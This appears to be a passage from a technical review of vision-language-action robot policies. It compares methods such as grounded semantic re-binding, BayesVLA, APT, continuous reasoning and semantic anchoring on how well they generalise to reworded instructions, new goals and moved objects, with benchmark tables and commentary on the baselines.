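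Grounded semantic re-binding changes VLA-Adapter so that a frozen language-only network, T5, encodes the instruction. VLA-Adapter's original language model still receives the image, but its instruction is always "perform the task". A new action network learns from scratch to combine the two networks' outputs. Training used only the ten original sentences, yet success on reworded instructions rose to 70.9%.

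Adding T5 without removing the original instruction made almost no difference to success (47.3%). To find out why, Yin and Zhang gave the two language inputs conflicting instructions. A wrong instruction in the original input cut success to 5.1%, while a wrong one in T5 left it at 44.0%. The action network had learned to rely on the original input, which was the less stable of the two.

The same approach raised SmolVLA from 4.5% to 49.1%, but raised π0.5 only from 73.6% to 75.6%. π0.5 already handled new wording fairly well, so Yin and Zhang kept its original instruction and used T5 as a supplement.

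ParaVLA, a small model, encodes words and images separately from the start. It succeeded in 92% of episodes with the original sentences and 91% with one handwritten rewording of each. Its developers describe this as near-perfect robustness, but the model scored 72.5% on the harder and more varied rewordings of LIBERO-Para, so the description holds only for mild rewording.

The objects stayed in their usual arrangement in all of these tests. An arm could pass them by using the sentence to choose among several memorised motions, so the gains are not evidence that it can handle moved objects. On a real robot with four objects in a fixed arrangement, the repaired VLA-Adapter was given the training sentences and succeeded every time on three of six tasks and never on the other three. With new wording, its success rate on one of the three tasks it had solved fell to 40%. The original model failed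 on all six tasks with either wording.

### What the scene allows and what the instruction asks for

A policy can also be split into a part that needs only the image and a part that needs the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* does this with Bayes' rule, in a system called BayesVLA:

π(a | o, l) ∝ π_p(a | o) · L(l | o, a)

The prior, π_p, is the probability of an action given the image alone. The likelihood, L, measures how well the instruction fits that action. The symbol ∝ means that the products still must be scaled to add up to 1.

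Suppose the instruction is "put the blue block on the plate", and the prior gives a reach for the red block a probability of 0.7 and a reach for the blue block 0.3. If the likelihood is 0.05 for the red reach and 0.95 for the blue one, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.035 and 0.285, which normalise to a probability of 0.89 for the blue reach. With a prior of 0.99 for red and 0.01 for blue, the same likelihoods give the blue reach a probability of only 0.16. A strong enough visual prior can therefore outweigh a correctly understood instruction, so the method works only if the prior gives several actions a substantial probability.

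BayesVLA uses AnyGrasp, a network trained on large datasets of grasps, to propose ways of gripping the objects in view. A second network then uses the instruction to rate the proposals, which can include grasps of objects that no demonstration picked up in that scene. Once the gripper has made contact, another network, trained first without language, generates the rest of the movement. In the reported experiments, BayesVLA generalised better than earlier methods to unseen instructions, objects and environments.

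*APT* uses the same formula but does not build a separate network for the likelihood. In its first stage, an action network with ten layers learns from images and movements alone, while the vision-language model stays frozen. In the second stage, the designers double the number of layers, which brings the network to about 100 million parameters, and let in the instruction. The features φᵢ that the vision-language model computes for the image and the instruction enter layer by layer through a learned gate:

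hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + σ(wᵢ) · φᵢ(o, l)

Here hᵢ is the output of layer *i* for the image and the words, and σ(wᵢ) is a number between 0 and 1.

This order of training is still subject to the limit I(a; l | o) ≤ H(l | o). If each scene comes with only one instruction, reading the instruction improves the training loss as little in the second stage as it would in single-stage training. *APT* argues that an untrained action network learns the visual shortcut first, and that its early training signals also damage the language model. After the first stage, the action network has already learned much of what images alone can teach, so further improvement has to come more from the instructions.

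A simulated pick-and-place test, taken over from BayesVLA, allows a check on this argument. Each table holds four objects, and the program varies the positions, the viewpoint and the instruction, so the arm has to use the words even with known objects. Success is in per cent:

| Training | Known objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
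| π0.5 | 84 | 70 | 86 | 50 |
| One stage | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| One stage, vision-language model protected | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Two stages, vision-language model protected | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Two stages | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

"Protected" means that training the action network could not alter the vision-language model. Protection alone brought almost no gain with unseen objects and a large loss with unseen containers, which suggests that damage to the vision-language model was not the main problem. Training in two stages helped with or without protection.

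Compared with one stage, two unprotected stages removed 83% of the failures with known objects and 64% of those with unseen ones, so the benefit was not specific to new language. The action network may have become better at handling objects, partly because the first stage gave it another 100,000 training steps.

On a real robot arm with 30 demonstrations per task, *APT* succeeded in 29 of 30 trials with known objects and 61 of 80 with unseen ones, compared with 27 and 36 for π0.5. New wording for known objects hardly affected either model. But when a single prompt contained two tasks, π0.5 nearly always failed because it kept carrying out the first, while *APT* usually moved on to the second. The two models had different pretraining data and used different formats for their movements, so the training order may not explain the whole difference.

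### Extra training signals

Wu and colleagues changed π0.5 so that it computes two vectors, which they call continuous thoughts, before it chooses a movement. An encoder compresses these vectors into codes, and a decoder expands the codes for the action network. A slowly updated copy of the model must also predict the demonstrated movement from the same codes. The training loss is

L = L_action + L_code + 0.1 · L_copy

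L_action is the error in the movements that the model predicts, and L_copy is the same error for its copy. L_code keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. L_copy is included because a code that a second network can use is less likely to be a shortcut that works only for the first.

In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) first measured how often π0's internal action signals could be matched to the right instruction as they fine-tuned it on LIBERO. The rate was 62.7% before fine-tuning and never returned to that level. Over six checkpoints, success on LIBERO-PRO rose and fell almost in step with this rate (a rank correlation of 0.94). More training on the demonstrations kept improving success on the ordinary tasks but eventually harmed generalisation.

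One remedy splits the signals in a middle layer into two parts during training. An extra loss moves the first part towards the correct instruction and away from others, using instruction encodings from a frozen network trained on videos of people handling objects. The second part can keep the details of the movement. The extra networks are used only during training, so the deployed robot runs the same architecture as before.

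### Both kinds of change in one table

These are the methods with scores for moved objects and for at least one kind of new instruction. Success is in per cent, averaged over the four suites on LIBERO-PRO:

| Model | Usual conditions | Objects moved | Reworded | New goal | Training and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Plus, from Tsagkas and colleagues* | | | | | |
| OTTER | 77.2 | 52.3 | 20.6 | – | LIBERO data only, frozen encoder |
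| w²VLA | 88.6 | 67.3 | 88.6 | – | LIBERO data only, frozen encoders, simulator gives positions |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 86.0 | 86.5 | – | Large-scale pretraining, score from another group |
| *LIBERO-Plus, from *APT** | | | | | |
| APT | 96.1 | 80.1 | 77.6 | – | Pretraining on four robot datasets |
| *LIBERO-PRO, from *APT** | | | | | |
| π0.5 | – | 20.8 | – | 0.8 | Scores match those of Zhou and colleagues |
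| LangForce | – | 6.8 | – | 21.0 | Different vision-language model from π0.5 |
| APT | – | 27.0 | – | 27.8 | Two stages, all parts trained |
| *LIBERO-PRO, from Wu and colleagues* | | | | | |
| π0.5 | – | 26.8 | 94.5 | 24.8 | 20 episodes per task |
| Continuous reasoning | – | 39.3 | 94.9 | 37.1 | Starts from π0.5, 20 episodes per task |
| *Real two-armed robot, from Xu and colleagues* | | | | | |
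| π0 | 75.0 | 32.5 | 75.0 | 30.0 | 200 demonstrations per task |
| π0 with semantic anchoring | 92.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 | Same demonstrations |

Rows are comparable only within the same group of experiments, and even there the training often differs. The two sets of LIBERO-Plus results may use different versions of the benchmark. Tsagkas and colleagues list the original π0 at 61.0% on reworded instructions and 70.4% on changed layouts, while *APT* lists it at 58.8% and 68.9%. The unmodified π0.5 beats both w²VLA and APT on changed layouts, probably because its training data is much broader.

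Lian and colleagues designed LangForce to make actions depend more on the instruction. *APT* reports that on LIBERO-PRO, LangForce does far better than π0.5 on new goals but worse on moved objects, and suggests that a model made to rely more on words may make too little use of visual input. Such a reversal would be strong evidence that the two tests depend on different abilities, since a difference in general skill could not produce it.

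However, the reversal depends on which π0.5 scores one uses. Wu and colleagues measured higher scores for π0.5, which put it ahead of LangForce on both tests. With those scores, APT's lead over π0.5 also shrinks from 27 points to 3 on new goals and almost disappears on moved objects.

Continuous reasoning raised success on both tests by about 12 points over π0.5, but the π0.5 scores may be rounded or come from a different set of runs. Each suite's score is based on 200 episodes, so about half of the scores should end in .5, yet all sixteen for π0.5 are whole numbers. A safer baseline is the version that Wu and colleagues trained without the thoughts, which scored 32.5% on moved objects and 28.6% on new goals. Against that version, the gains are 6.8 and 8.5 points.

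Removing any one of the four tested components lowered the scores for both moved objects and new goals, while the score for reworded instructions stayed between 94.9% and 96.5%. This suggests that moved objects and new goals both require the arm to abandon its usual path, which reworded instructions on LIBERO-PRO mostly do not. The gain over π0.5 on moved objects was uneven, with success rising by 35.5 points in the Object suite but falling by 2 in the Spatial suite.

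On the real robot, semantic anchoring raised success by 25 points with moved objects and 30 points with requests for new combinations of objects, but by only 10 points with reworded instructions, even though it looks like a repair for language. Much of this improvement was general, because success under the usual conditions also rose by 17.5 points. The gap in success between usual and moved positions narrowed from 42.5 to 35.0 points, and the gap for new combinations narrowed from 45.0 to 32.5. Each score appears to come from 40 trials, so both changes in the gap are smaller than one standard error.
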